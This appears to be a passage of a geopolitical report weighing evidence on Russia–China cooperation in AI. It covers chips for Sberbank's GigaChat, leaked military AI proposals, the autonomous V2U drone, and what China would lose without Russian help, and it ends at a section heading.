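Foreign investment in Russian technology start-ups has almost disappeared. bne IntelliNews reported 158 venture capital deals in Russian IT in 2023, worth $71 million in total, 83% less than the year before. Disclosed AI investment between Russia and China was higher than that even in 2019, which had the smallest total of the years in which CSET found any. In the third quarter of 2024, the only public deal by a foreign investor was an international company's $112,200 investment in a Moscow developer of AI assistants for sales departments,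 according to Realnoe Vremya's *Venture investments as a love for art*.

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *China Is Pragmatic About Investing in russia* (2026) puts China's accumulated investment in Russia across all industries at around $17.4 billion and says it has not grown since 2022. Ukraine has an interest in presenting the partnership as weak, but SWP also found Chinese companies hesitant to invest. Sanctions give China and Russia a reason to hide new deals, so the lack of disclosed investment is weaker evidence that little is being invested than it was in 2020.

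### Chinese chips for GigaChat

Sberbank owns GigaChat, Russia's flagship AI model. On 20 May 2026, while Putin was in Beijing, the bank's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television he was "hoping" to use Chinese chips for it, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. Gref did not say which ones. The most likely are from Huawei's Ascend 950 family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

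Sberbank needs a new supplier because Nvidia stopped selling to Russia almost immediately after the invasion. Dobrynin (2025), in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, cites an anonymous expert close to the bank's AI team who thought the bank had acquired about 9,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, since February 2022, though Dobrynin could not confirm this figure. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. Russian buyers can get chips through countries such as Kazakhstan, but only slowly and in small numbers, and Nvidia does not honour the warranty if they burn out.

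The most advanced Chinese chips are scarce too. Huawei designs the Ascend 950, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes it. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones, and many of the chips it produces do not work. A processor takes an estimated eight months to produce, according to Tom's Hardware. If SMIC had started on a chip for Sberbank the day Gref spoke, it would have been ready in January 2027.

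Memory is another constraint. An AI chip has stacks of very fast memory next to the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028.

Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and Chinese companies want more than it can produce. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion worth. That is nearly half of the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from all its AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba and Tencent are also buying. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), published in August by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), also describes compute as scarce in China.

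Scarcity does not fully explain why Sberbank has to wait. If the bank wanted another 9,000 chips, Huawei could supply them with 1.2% of its planned 950PR output, which would barely delay deliveries to ByteDance. A Chinese government determined to build up Russian AI could presumably arrange this, so whether Sberbank gets its chips will be a fairly good test of how much Beijing cares about the partnership. The delivery would do little to change the balance with the US, since 9,000 chips are less than 2% of what one American company bought in a year.

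Sberbank would also need more than one kind of chip to train and run models. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running them, especially for the first step, when the model processes the user's question. The 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, is for training. Even the Ascend 950 trails Nvidia's H200, according to Bryanski.

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report that Huawei had delivered any of these chips to Sberbank. A delivery may have gone unreported, since the bank and its suppliers have good reasons to keep it quiet. Some Chinese hardware has reached Russia. Tom's Hardware describes Sberbank's current equipment as a mixture of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products. *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), a study of Russian leaders' views of China, reports that VTB, another state-owned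 bank, has begun to use Chinese GPUs. On this evidence, cooperation on chips consists of trade, in unknown but probably modest quantities.

Sberbank is also trying to make its own chips. In January 2026 it bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion rubles ($356 million). But Element mostly makes chips for defence and industry, and Russia's most advanced factories aim to reach by 2030 a production standard that leading manufacturers reached about 25 years earlier.

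On 30 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the bank had a prototype AI processor that combines optics with electronics and performs more than 1 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The two figures may refer to different kinds of calculation, but the prototype clearly can't replace an Ascend chip yet.

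American export controls give Russia and China a reason to cooperate on chips, but also limit how much they can help each other. Russia wants Chinese chips because it cannot buy American ones, and China has few to spare, partly because the controls limit what its factories can produce.

### Russia's offer of energy

Russia is better supplied with electricity than with chips. Kirill Dmitriev, head of the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund, told journalists in Beijing in May 2026 that Russia "can provide the cheapest energy for artificial intelligence in the world". He added that he was talking to Chinese partners about projects in AI, logistics and infrastructure, according to Global Village Space's *China is Russia's 'most powerful strategic partner'*.

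Data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, so the offer makes some sense. But chips are Chinese companies' scarcest equipment, and a company that accepted would have to install them in Russia, which is under sanctions, to save money on electricity it can buy at home. The offer would become more attractive if Huawei's chip output grew much faster than China's power supply.

Dmitriev named no project, price or partner, so this is still a declared intention. His job is to attract foreign money to Russia, and he would probably describe its advantages to any willing investor in similar terms.

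### Russian use of Chinese models

Chinese models have spread in Russia much more easily than Chinese chips. Hamilton and Stent write that DeepSeek has become the most popular large language model in the country. They see this as part of Russia's growing dependence on China, which also includes smartphones, laptops and cloud services.

Russians who use DeepSeek's own chatbot depend on the company, which can read their questions and stop providing the service. Those who have downloaded the published weights no longer depend on DeepSeek, because it cannot take the weights back. But they need chips to run the model, so the chip shortage limits how much Russia can gain from free models.

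Neither use amounts to cooperation with DeepSeek beyond trade. A Ukrainian company could download the same file, and that would not show that Ukraine and China were joining forces. Cooperation would begin if DeepSeek's engineers did something for Russian users that they do not do for everyone, such as sharing unpublished weights or helping to adapt a model to Russian hardware, and the chatbot's popularity is not evidence that they have.

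A free model can still strengthen Russia, which is what matters for P3. But Russia can use published weights even if its relations with China are bad, so driving the two governments apart would not end this help.

Sberbank has studied DeepSeek's models closely and compared them with GigaChat Max, then its own most advanced model. It found that DeepSeek was better at scientific tasks and GigaChat at banking, according to The Paypers. Sberbank was testing its own product, so the result favoring GigaChat is less convincing than the one favoring DeepSeek.

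In February 2025, about five weeks after Putin told Sberbank to work with China on AI, the bank said it planned joint research. The Paypers' headline named DeepSeek as the partner Sberbank wanted, but Dobrynin, citing Reuters, mentions only "Chinese researchers". The difference matters because joint work with DeepSeek would link Russia to one of China's best laboratories, while "Chinese researchers" could mean a few professors.

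In April 2026, Moscow State University set up a closed AI centre around Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, who directs the university's AI institute, with money from VTB and the billionaire Oleg Deripaska. According to Hamilton and Stent, the centre plans joint laboratories with a university in Shenzhen that Moscow State runs with the Beijing Institute of Technology. If the laboratories open and produce research, they will count as joint development, and any papers will be easy to find.

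Hamilton and Stent expect such projects to be more a Russian attempt to acquire Chinese know-how than a partnership. US European Command paid for their study, which looked for limits to cooperation by examining where Russian and Chinese interests diverge. If they are right, the number of joint papers could keep rising while most of the knowledge moved from China to Russia.

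## Military cooperation: drone parts, leaked plans and joint talks

The strongest evidence for P2, the claim that Russia and China are joining forces in AI, is military. It includes billions of dollars' worth of electronics, an autonomous drone full of Chinese parts, leaked proposals to develop AI weapons together, and reports that each army has trained the other's soldiers. But much of it comes from intelligence agencies and leaks, so it is harder to check than a count of scientific papers.

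### China's share of sanctioned technology

China sells Russia large quantities of dual-use goods, such as chips and drone motors, which have both civilian and military uses. The *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that China accounted for 90% of all sanctioned technology entering Russia in 2026 and has sold Russia $10.3 billion worth of goods on the Common High Priority List since 2022. The list covers the 50 types of goods that the US, the EU, the UK and Japan consider most important to Russian weapons production, from integrated circuits to machine tools.

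The commission's staff took both figures from the press. The 90% comes from an April 2026 Bloomberg report, whose sources were people "familiar with official statistics", according to The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026). Those sources put the share a year earlier at roughly 80%. Kyiv Post's *China Becomes Main Gateway for Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* notes that they gave no detailed breakdown, so others can't check which goods they counted. DW applies the 90% to 2025, which is more plausible because the statistics already existed in April 2026.

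Researchers have made their own estimates of China's share of the 50 types of goods on the priority list. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that it had risen from 32% in 2021 to 89% in 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* put the share at about 75% in one edition (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) and at 75% to 85% in the next (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

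Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the Kyiv researchers add up what other countries report selling to it and calculate China's share of the total. The total is almost certainly too low, because the United Arab Emirates reports nothing and, according to the commission, Chinese companies have shipped drone engines to Russia labelled as "industrial refrigeration units". China's share could be too low or too high, because missing Chinese sales lower it and missing Emirati sales raise it.

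China's share also rose because other countries stopped selling. Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. Suppose Russia bought $100 worth before the war, $28 of it from China, and now buys $45 worth, $36 of it from China. China's share has nearly tripled, from 28% to 80%, but its sales have grown by less than a third.

Even growth in sales can be misleading, because Chinese companies have raised their prices. The value of Chinese ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025). The study also found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for everyone else, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying about four times what China's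 other customers paid, though they warn that such results depend heavily on the method. Some of the markup may cover the risk of American sanctions, but these prices look more like those of sellers exploiting a customer with few alternatives than those of an ally.

The $10.3 billion comes from an investigation by the British newspaper The Telegraph. According to Army Recognition's *China supplies $10.3 billion in manufacturing parts for Russia’s Oreshnik ballistic missile*, the sum includes about $4.9 billion of microchips and memory boards and $3.1 billion of machine tools. The commission describes the whole sum as goods on the priority list. Among other summaries of the investigation, Babel's *China supplies Russia with equipment for the production of the “Oreshnik”* says the same of all the goods it mentions, while UNN's *China supplies Russia with equipment for producing Oreshnik* says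 that only some are on the list. China says that its exports are civilian and commercial.

These sales are trade, the third of the five levels of cooperation, and many of the goods have little to do with AI. One of the machine tools, for example, was a Chinese lathe at a factory that makes ballistic missiles. The sales clearly help the Russian army, which matters for P3, the claim that cooperation materially strengthens the two countries against the US, but they are weaker evidence of an alliance. In August 2024 India sold Russia $137 million worth of priority electronics and similar goods, more than any country except China. Sales fell to $7 million the next month, after a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks. India sold these goods for profit and cut back when the risk increased, without joining forces with Russia.

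### The V2U drone

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, has a much clearer connection to AI. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published a description of it in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined the wreckage, estimated that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May. The drone takes off from a catapult and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead.

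Jamming can cut off a drone from satellite navigation and from its operator. HUR thinks the V2U copes by comparing live pictures from its camera with images of the terrain stored on board. Its downward-pointing laser sensor may also help it match the shape of the ground. HUR says the drone can use AI to search for targets and choose between them. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle over a village in the Kharkiv region, recognising each other by the colours on their wings. He said they then attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. If the drones chose these targets themselves, their software was either bad at telling civilians from soldiers or set to treat civilian vehicles as targets.

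It is unclear how autonomous the drones are. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites Ukrainian analysts who found V2Us without the radio parts an operator would need, and concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. HUR, however, found a modem that allows an operator to control the drone manually through a mobile phone network. Both findings may be right, since Russia has changed the design over time. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes a later strike on 6 July 2026 in which a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians.

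Most of the V2U's parts are Chinese. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, lists parts including the engine, GPS module, solid-state drive, rangefinder and speed controllers. The onboard computer is the Chinese Leetop A203, whose board provides power and connections, but its processor, which runs the AI's calculations, is a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia.

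Some accounts leave this out. *Shooting Starlink*, an investigation by the exiled Russian outlet The Insider, says the drone "runs on Chinese AI modules". The commission's staff mention "Chinese minicomputers" but not Nvidia.

Bondar studied 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that US-based companies accounted for more than half of them, including 57% of the processors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9%. This is compatible with the Chinese share of 75% to 90% in the trade figures, because Bondar counted components by the home country of the company behind them, while the trade researchers counted goods by the country that exported them. An Nvidia module that a Russian buyer orders from a shop in Shenzhen is American in Bondar's count and Chinese in the trade data. Risinger and Hilgenstock, who count Hong Kong separately from mainland China, found that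 Hong Kong had replaced Western countries as a source of processors for Russia. They suspect that many of these chips are Western products shipped through Hong Kong.

The origin of the V2U's software is less clear. Long War Journal could not establish which company developed the drone. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Russia is using the V2U "to train its neural network". This suggests that the Russians control the software, though they may have started from somebody else's model. According to Bondar, Russian developers usually adapt open-weight models instead of building their own. They use Western models such as Llama and Mistral as well as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek.

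Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service went further in June 2025, saying that Chinese companies were supplying both hardware and AI software for Russian drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025). The Army's summary does not name a program or a company. Ukraine also wants its allies to put pressure on China, so the claim needs more support than the summary provides.

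Chinese parts alone do not show that Chinese engineers helped develop the drone's AI, because anyone can buy a motor or a minicomputer. The V2U also has a Japanese image sensor and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and the SIM card does not show that Ukraine helped build the drone. Joint development would require Chinese engineers to have worked on the drone itself, for example by adapting target-recognition software to its camera. HUR's list of suppliers includes two Chinese companies, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. It describes them as suppliers of components, so on present evidence the V2U is another case of trade rather than joint development.

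### The Guangzhou documents

The best evidence that the two countries have considered developing military AI together comes from documents that The Insider published in July 2026 with Der Spiegel and Le Monde. They are four slide presentations and a ten-page "working protocol" on air defence that Russian and Chinese officials signed in Moscow on 5 June 2023. According to The Insider, Chinese speakers gave all four presentations at a secret China–Russia forum on military technology in Guangzhou in November 2023. Meduza's *Russia and China discussed plans to destroy Starlink satellites* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the forum met again in December 2024.

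Two of the presentations included plans for AI weapons. Li Rong, of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, proposed that Russia and China jointly develop swarms of loitering munitions, drones that wait in the air for a target and then crash into it. China makes 160 types but has almost no experience using them in combat. Russia would share what it had learned at the front, and China would contribute AI and mass production.

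Chen Wang, of the China North Vehicle Research Institute, analysed how Ukraine had destroyed Russian armoured vehicles and proposed that China and Russia develop a new one together. It would have an uncrewed turret, its own drone swarm and an AI system to protect it from incoming weapons. Under the plan in the speaker's notes, China would supply chips and electronics and Russia would supply raw materials, to get around sanctions.

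The Insider reports no Russian reply, budget, contract or prototype for either proposal. If Russia had accepted one and engineers had started work, that would be joint development, the fourth level, and P2 would be true of military AI. The Insider writes that the results of the bargain are "already visible in Ukraine" and gives the V2U as its example, but a drone with Chinese parts from commercial suppliers is not evidence that anyone acted on Li's proposal. The commission's staff correctly write that China "is proposing" joint development, but their heading, "Leaked documents indicate deepening cooperation on AI-driven weapons of the future", overstates the evidence.

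The air defence project was much further along. The protocol names the organisations involved, sets a schedule and specifies how the system should perform against ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The Insider slightly overstates the outcome when it says the Chinese delegation "left with an arms contract". The protocol only required Russia to send a draft contract by August and scheduled contract talks for the end of the year. The Insider mentions automated missile control in this project, but not AI.

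A separate leak includes a June 2024 contract in which Russia's state arms exporter agreed to give a Chinese company technical documents for "Sword", an automated command system for amphibious landings, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia Helping China Develop Command & Control System for Amphibious Operations* (2025). Journalists say in The Insider's *Documents confirm Russia is helping China develop a system* that they have verified information about the purchase.

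| Project | Leaked document | Stage | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms of loitering munitions | Chinese slides, November 2023 | Proposal | None specific to these slides |
| Armoured vehicle with AI | Chinese slides, November 2023 | Proposal | None specific to these slides |
| Air and missile defence | Signed protocol, June 2023 | Agreed plan, with a contract still to negotiate | Flight records |
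| "Sword" command system | Contract for €4.284 million, June 2024 | Sale of technical documents | Verification by The Insider |

The flight records are good evidence that the protocol is genuine. Nine of the 16 Chinese officials in the delegation flew from Beijing to Moscow under a single booking on 28 May 2023, the first day of the talks, and the names on the booking match the list attached to the protocol. A forger would have needed access to the passenger data. The officials flew home shortly after the signing, and Russian officials made further trips to Beijing that August and December, roughly as scheduled. The Kyiv Independent has also used another leak and press photographs to trace visits to Moscow by Chinese military procurement officials in 2023.

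These records do not authenticate the slides about AI. The Insider says that errors in the Russian text of a different presentation, on how to destroy the Starlink satellite network, show that its authors were Chinese, but it describes no separate check of Li's or Chen's slides. An anonymous source gave the documents to Der Spiegel, and a source can mix real papers with false or altered ones. *How Russia is Helping China Prepare to Seize Taiwan*, by the British defence institute RUSI, considers this risk in its analysis of about 800 pages of leaked arms contracts. Its experts thought the contracts appeared genuine but accepted that someone might have altered or removed parts. The slides about AI are probably real too, given the other documents they came with, but even if they are, they prove only that two Chinese researchers wanted Russia to take part.

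The two arms industries have kept working together since then. Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience?*, a study for the American research group C4ADS, finds that some Russian defence production is moving into China and that weapons know-how flows in both directions, on unequal terms. Maggard describes "a resilient defense industrial and technological axis" as the worst case that could emerge in the future.

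### What intelligence services say

*China and Russia*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 annual report, offers the most direct official support for P2. According to the service, joint research and development "has intensified markedly" because of Western sanctions and covers AI, robotics, stealth technology and satellite communications. If this is right, the two countries have reached the fourth level in AI.

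The service presumably has secret sources, and Estonia has watched Russia closely for decades, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the service names no project, laboratory or weapon, and doesn't say how much joint research there was before. An increase from two small AI projects to six, for example, would be a marked intensification but would make very little difference to either army.

The US Army was more cautious in December 2025. It described AI cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "still in its early phase", and thought China was probably helping Russia with AI. The Army used only public sources, which may explain the difference in tone. Cooperation could also be growing quickly while still at an early stage.

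### Combat experience and battlefield data

Li's proposed exchange of Russian experience for Chinese technology has partly happened, at least in the training of soldiers. The EU says it has verified that China's military trained Russian troops who later fought in Ukraine, according to National Security Journal's *A Secret July 2025 Agreement Reportedly Brought Russian Soldiers to China*. Reuters reported that 200 troops were trained, mainly in using drones. China called the accusation "slander". Arab News' *China training Russian troops for Ukraine combat* (2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Die Welt, based on secret documents, that European intelligence agencies believed China had trained hundreds of Russians in drones and electronic countermeasures.

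Chinese soldiers have also received combat training in Russia, according to a report in The Economist relayed by ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026). China has not fought a war since 1979, so it has a lot to learn from Russia's army, which has been fighting for more than four years.

The two countries can do this training without developing AI together. A Russian officer who explains how to fly a drone through jamming shares experience that helps Chinese officers improve their tactics, but engineers need data to train target-recognition software, such as thousands of hours of drone video with each tank and truck labeled. Russia now has such data. In 2025 its army began systematically collecting drone video, operators' control data and the results of strikes, partly to train AI, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

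If Russia gave these recordings to a Chinese laboratory and received better software in return, that would be useful joint development. There seems to be no public evidence of such an exchange. The commission's staff write only that Russia "may be sharing data on the performance of Western weapons", which could mean a dataset or a few written reports.

Russia's army might also struggle to use what it received from China in return. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* finds that the army has little difficulty with Chinese components, which soldiers can use without changing how their units work. It has done much worse with targeting data from China, because of language, training and the two forces' limited ability to work together. A shared AI system for finding targets would probably run into the same problems.

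### Talks on autonomous weapons

Russian and Chinese officials have also met in Beijing to discuss military uses of AI. According to a short news summary by Sumability, *Russia and China Meet to Discuss Coordination on Military AI, Raising Concerns*, they shared their assessments and agreed to coordinate more closely on lethal autonomous weapons, including in the UN expert group on the subject. Xi and Putin named this group in their statement of May 2026.

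If the officials meet regularly, the talks will count as an agreed mechanism, which is the second level. But rivals also arrange such talks, as Trump and Xi did the same month.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Guangzhou forum was the third of its kind, and the public knew nothing about any of them until the leak in 2026. About 80 delegates attended the fourth, in Yekaterinburg in December 2024, and the organisers made them return even the printed programme. Before the leak, anyone who searched public sources might have wrongly concluded that no such forum existed.

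Finding no trace of a joint project is stronger evidence that none exists in civilian research than in military research, because scientists want to publish their papers and companies want to advertise their products. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a joint project exists. A civilian project would have a 90% chance of leaving public traces, and a military one only 20%. If the analyst searches and finds nothing, the probability that the project exists falls to about 9% if it is civilian, but only to about 44% if it is military. This is why the lack of public evidence for joint military AI should change people's minds much less than the small number of joint papers.

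Weapons that Russia uses in Ukraine are a partial exception, because Ukrainian specialists take the wreckage apart. If Russia were regularly using a drone that it had developed with China, these specialists would have a good chance of finding signs of it, though they might not be able to tell who wrote the software. They can't examine weapons that are still in a laboratory or that only China has. An expert quoted by The Insider expected the joint air defence system to enter service around 2030, and a swarm that Li proposed in 2023 could easily still be in development.

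Secrecy makes joint military AI harder to rule out, but not more likely. In the example, the analyst's confidence that it exists falls slightly, from 50% to 44%. The claim that the two countries are secretly building AI weapons together still needs positive evidence, and the best available is two sets of Chinese slides and a sentence from Estonian intelligence. The forum's next meeting is due in St Petersburg at the end of 2026.

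## How much Russia adds to China's AI

P3 claims that cooperation materially strengthens Russia and China against the US. One way to test it is to ask what each country would lose if the trade, joint research, military training and coordinated votes all stopped tomorrow. China would lose any Russian contribution that it could neither replace nor do without. The size of that loss differs between frontier models, military AI and diplomacy. China's loss matters more to the race argument than Russia's, because only China is near the American frontier.

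### Research budgets, compute and scientists

In 2023 China spent about 2.6% of its GDP on research and development and Russia about 0.94%, according to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because China's economy was about nine times the size of Russia's. Multiplying them by GDP gives rough sums:

| 2023 | China | Russia | Ratio |
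|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP spent on research | 2.6% | 0.94% | 2.8 to 1 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | $18 trillion | $2 trillion | 9 to 1 |
| Research spending at market exchange rates | $470 billion | $19 billion | 25 to 1 |
| Research spending adjusted for local prices | $900 billion | $60 billion | 15 to 1 |

The last row is fairer to Russia, where salaries and many other costs are lower. But even if Russia gave China its entire research budget, including the money for medicine and submarines, Chinese spending would rise by only 4% to 7%. Weichert claims that the two countries could beat America together, though neither was likely to do so alone. With such a small increase, that would be right only if China were already very close to winning or if Russia had something that China cannot buy. Russia is not catching up either. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*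 (Kiselev, 2026) reports that the country's research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010.

The gap in compute is at least as wide. Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built the country's best supercomputers before the 2022 sanctions, mostly with Nvidia chips released in 2017 and 2020. The fastest has dropped out of the top 100 in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to *消失的大国* ("The great power that disappeared"), an August 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. Its real position is probably worse, since many owners of large AI clusters don't submit them. Sberbank may have acquired about 9,000 more processors since the invasion, but the Chinese food delivery company mentioned earlier used more than five times as many to train one model.

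In October 2026 Ukrainian drones also hit Sberbank and Yandex sites with roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies have restored most services, but full repairs could take up to six months.

Few good comparisons of the two countries' models exist. GZERO Media's 2023 count of significant systems is too old to be much use. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares whole national AI sectors, ranks Russia 28th, according to Hamilton and Stent. A low rank for the sector doesn't rule out one or two good companies, and Yandex's browser, which includes an AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users. But Kiselev describes Russian products such as GigaChat as niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state.

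Russia has also lost many of the people who might have improved its AI. According to the commission's staff, scientists have emigrated since the invasion of Ukraine, and the government has cut funding for civilian research. Some of those who left now work with American companies. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, set up Nebius Group in the Netherlands, which signed a multibillion-dollar agreement in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

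### Putin's "one of three"

Putin describes Russia's position very differently. In May 2026 he told reporters in Astana that Russia was perhaps "one of three" countries with a chance of developing sovereign AI, and was doing so, according to TASS's *Russia is one of three countries developing sovereign AI, Putin says*. On 28 October he said that Russia had the full chain for creating generative models, including two large language models of its own, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. The same day he told African leaders that only the US, China and Russia had a full set of sovereign technologies, according to the state broadcaster RT.

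Whether Putin is right depends on what a country must make for itself, and it is hard to find a definition that gives exactly the three countries he named. If a country only has to train a large language model, Russia qualifies with GigaChat and YandexGPT, but so do several others, including France with Mistral. Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, put the number of such countries at seven in an interview with Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters. If a country must also make the chips, Russia does not qualify, because Sberbank relies on Western and Chinese ones. China would have trouble qualifying too, since its factories make little of the fast memory that AI chips need.

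In slides that use a different ranking, officials at Russia's Ministry of Economic Development list only the US and China as leaders and put Russia among the countries "trying to catch up", with India, EU members, South Korea and Japan. The Indian think tank Gateway House also doesn't consider Russia a contender at the American or Chinese level, though it views Russian AI fairly favourably, citing a medical AI platform that 2,000 hospitals use.

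Vedyakhin thinks Russia is only about six to nine months behind the US and China, according to HackerNoon's *AI is like a nuclear project*. His bank makes GigaChat, so he has an interest in making the gap look small, but a developer that is behind can stay fairly close by using other developers' open-weight models. Even if he is right, Chinese developers have little to learn from GigaChat, because they reached the same point six to nine months earlier.

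### What China would lose in frontier models

China's frontier laboratories would probably lose almost nothing if cooperation with Russia ended. They show no public sign of depending on Russian chips, data centres or models, and fewer than one in 1,000 Chinese AI papers in the 2010s had a Russian co-author.

Russia's mathematicians are a more plausible contribution. The Soviet Union invested heavily in basic science, and the ifeng commentary notes that many Russian-speaking scientists work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But according to the commentary, the best scientists Russia trains spend their peak years abroad, mainly in the US and Britain. China could lose the Russian programmers that Huawei employs in Moscow unless they moved, which would hurt Huawei a little. Frontier training now takes huge numbers of chips and engineers as well as good ideas, and China already has far more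 engineers than Russia.

Russia's offer of energy also looks weaker than it did when Kirill Dmitriev promised the world's cheapest power for AI. According to Hamilton and Stent, China stopped importing Russian electricity in January 2026 because it cost more than Chinese electricity for the first time. Electricity might still be cheaper for a Chinese-owned data centre next to a Russian power station, but the owner would risk sanctions and Ukrainian drone attacks. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions* reports that Putin also wants to use Russia's growing nuclear capacity to expand the country's own AI computing.

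Russia supplies only about 10% of the gas China uses, according to the commission's figures, and China burns little of its gas to make electricity. Losing Russian gas would be expensive for other industries but would hardly affect data centres.

Helium may be the Russian export that matters most to Chinese AI. Chipmakers need it, and China imports 85% of its helium. Hamilton and Stent report that Qatar provided 54% of those imports in 2025 and that Russian shipments grew by 60% that year. Disruption to gas processing in Qatar has since made the Russian supply more valuable. If Russian shipments stopped now, Chinese chipmakers might have to pay more or cut production until they found a replacement. But selling helium is ordinary trade, and few people would describe it as joining forces in AI.

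### What China would lose in military AI

China would lose more in military AI, because Russia has recent combat experience and China has none. Both armies can buy the hardware. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 used a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that Russia is not supposed to be able to buy, according to Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026). But Chinese engineers can't buy the knowledge of how such a drone performs when an enemy is jamming it, hiding from it and shooting at it.

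This knowledge is useful for the kind of AI that Russia's industry makes. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian companies published in October 2026, found that they mainly use AI to help drones navigate without GPS and recognise people and vehicles. Both tasks are much harder in a war than on a test range.

Russian drone footage could help Chinese engineers build software that finds HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that both Ukraine and Taiwan have. The engineers can easily collect photographs of a clean launcher at a parade, but the software would probably find more real targets if it were trained on Russian footage of launchers under nets, between trees and through smoke. The commission's staff say that Chinese military journals show interest in data on HIMARS and other American systems that Taiwan uses.

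This data could be of only limited use to China. Ukraine's flat fields look little like Taiwan's mountains and cities, and a war over the island would begin at sea. Jamming and camouflage methods also change quickly, so old recordings become less useful. If cooperation stopped, China would keep the data it has already received and could learn some of the rest from public videos.

It is also unclear how much Russia shares. Russian counterintelligence officers have accused China of spying to learn from the war in Ukraine. If they are right, Russia is holding back at least some of what China wants. On the available evidence, without Russia's help China would lose useful lessons in drone warfare and perhaps some data, but it would keep its factories, its engineers and most of its software. Its military might lose more outside AI, in projects such as missile defence and submarines.

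### What China would lose in diplomacy

Russia is one of China's most dependable supporters in international bodies, but its vote alone changes little. Both countries have a veto in the UN Security Council, so China can block a resolution there without Russia. In the General Assembly, Russia has one vote out of 193. Russia has also backed China's efforts to move control of internet standards from independent technical bodies to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where governments make the decisions. Losing Russia's support would make China's campaign harder, but far from hopeless.

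Russia may be able to bring other governments into its cooperation with China. Gateway House says that Russia has its own AI alliance with 28 member countries, nearly as many as signed the WAICO agreement. But the alliance also gives Russia a way to compete with China. Russia wants to sell its state-controlled version of AI abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), and some of the likely customers are governments that China also wants to supply.

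Russia probably helps China most by keeping the US busy. In July 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the EU's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the US could then turn its full attention to China. *China's Useful Idiot* (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026) argues that Russia takes military, economic and political risks that benefit China. It also notes that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly promised in December 2025 to support China in a crisis over Taiwan. Losing the partnership would therefore be a serious strategic setback for Beijing, even if it had no effect on Chinese AI.

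### What Russia gains

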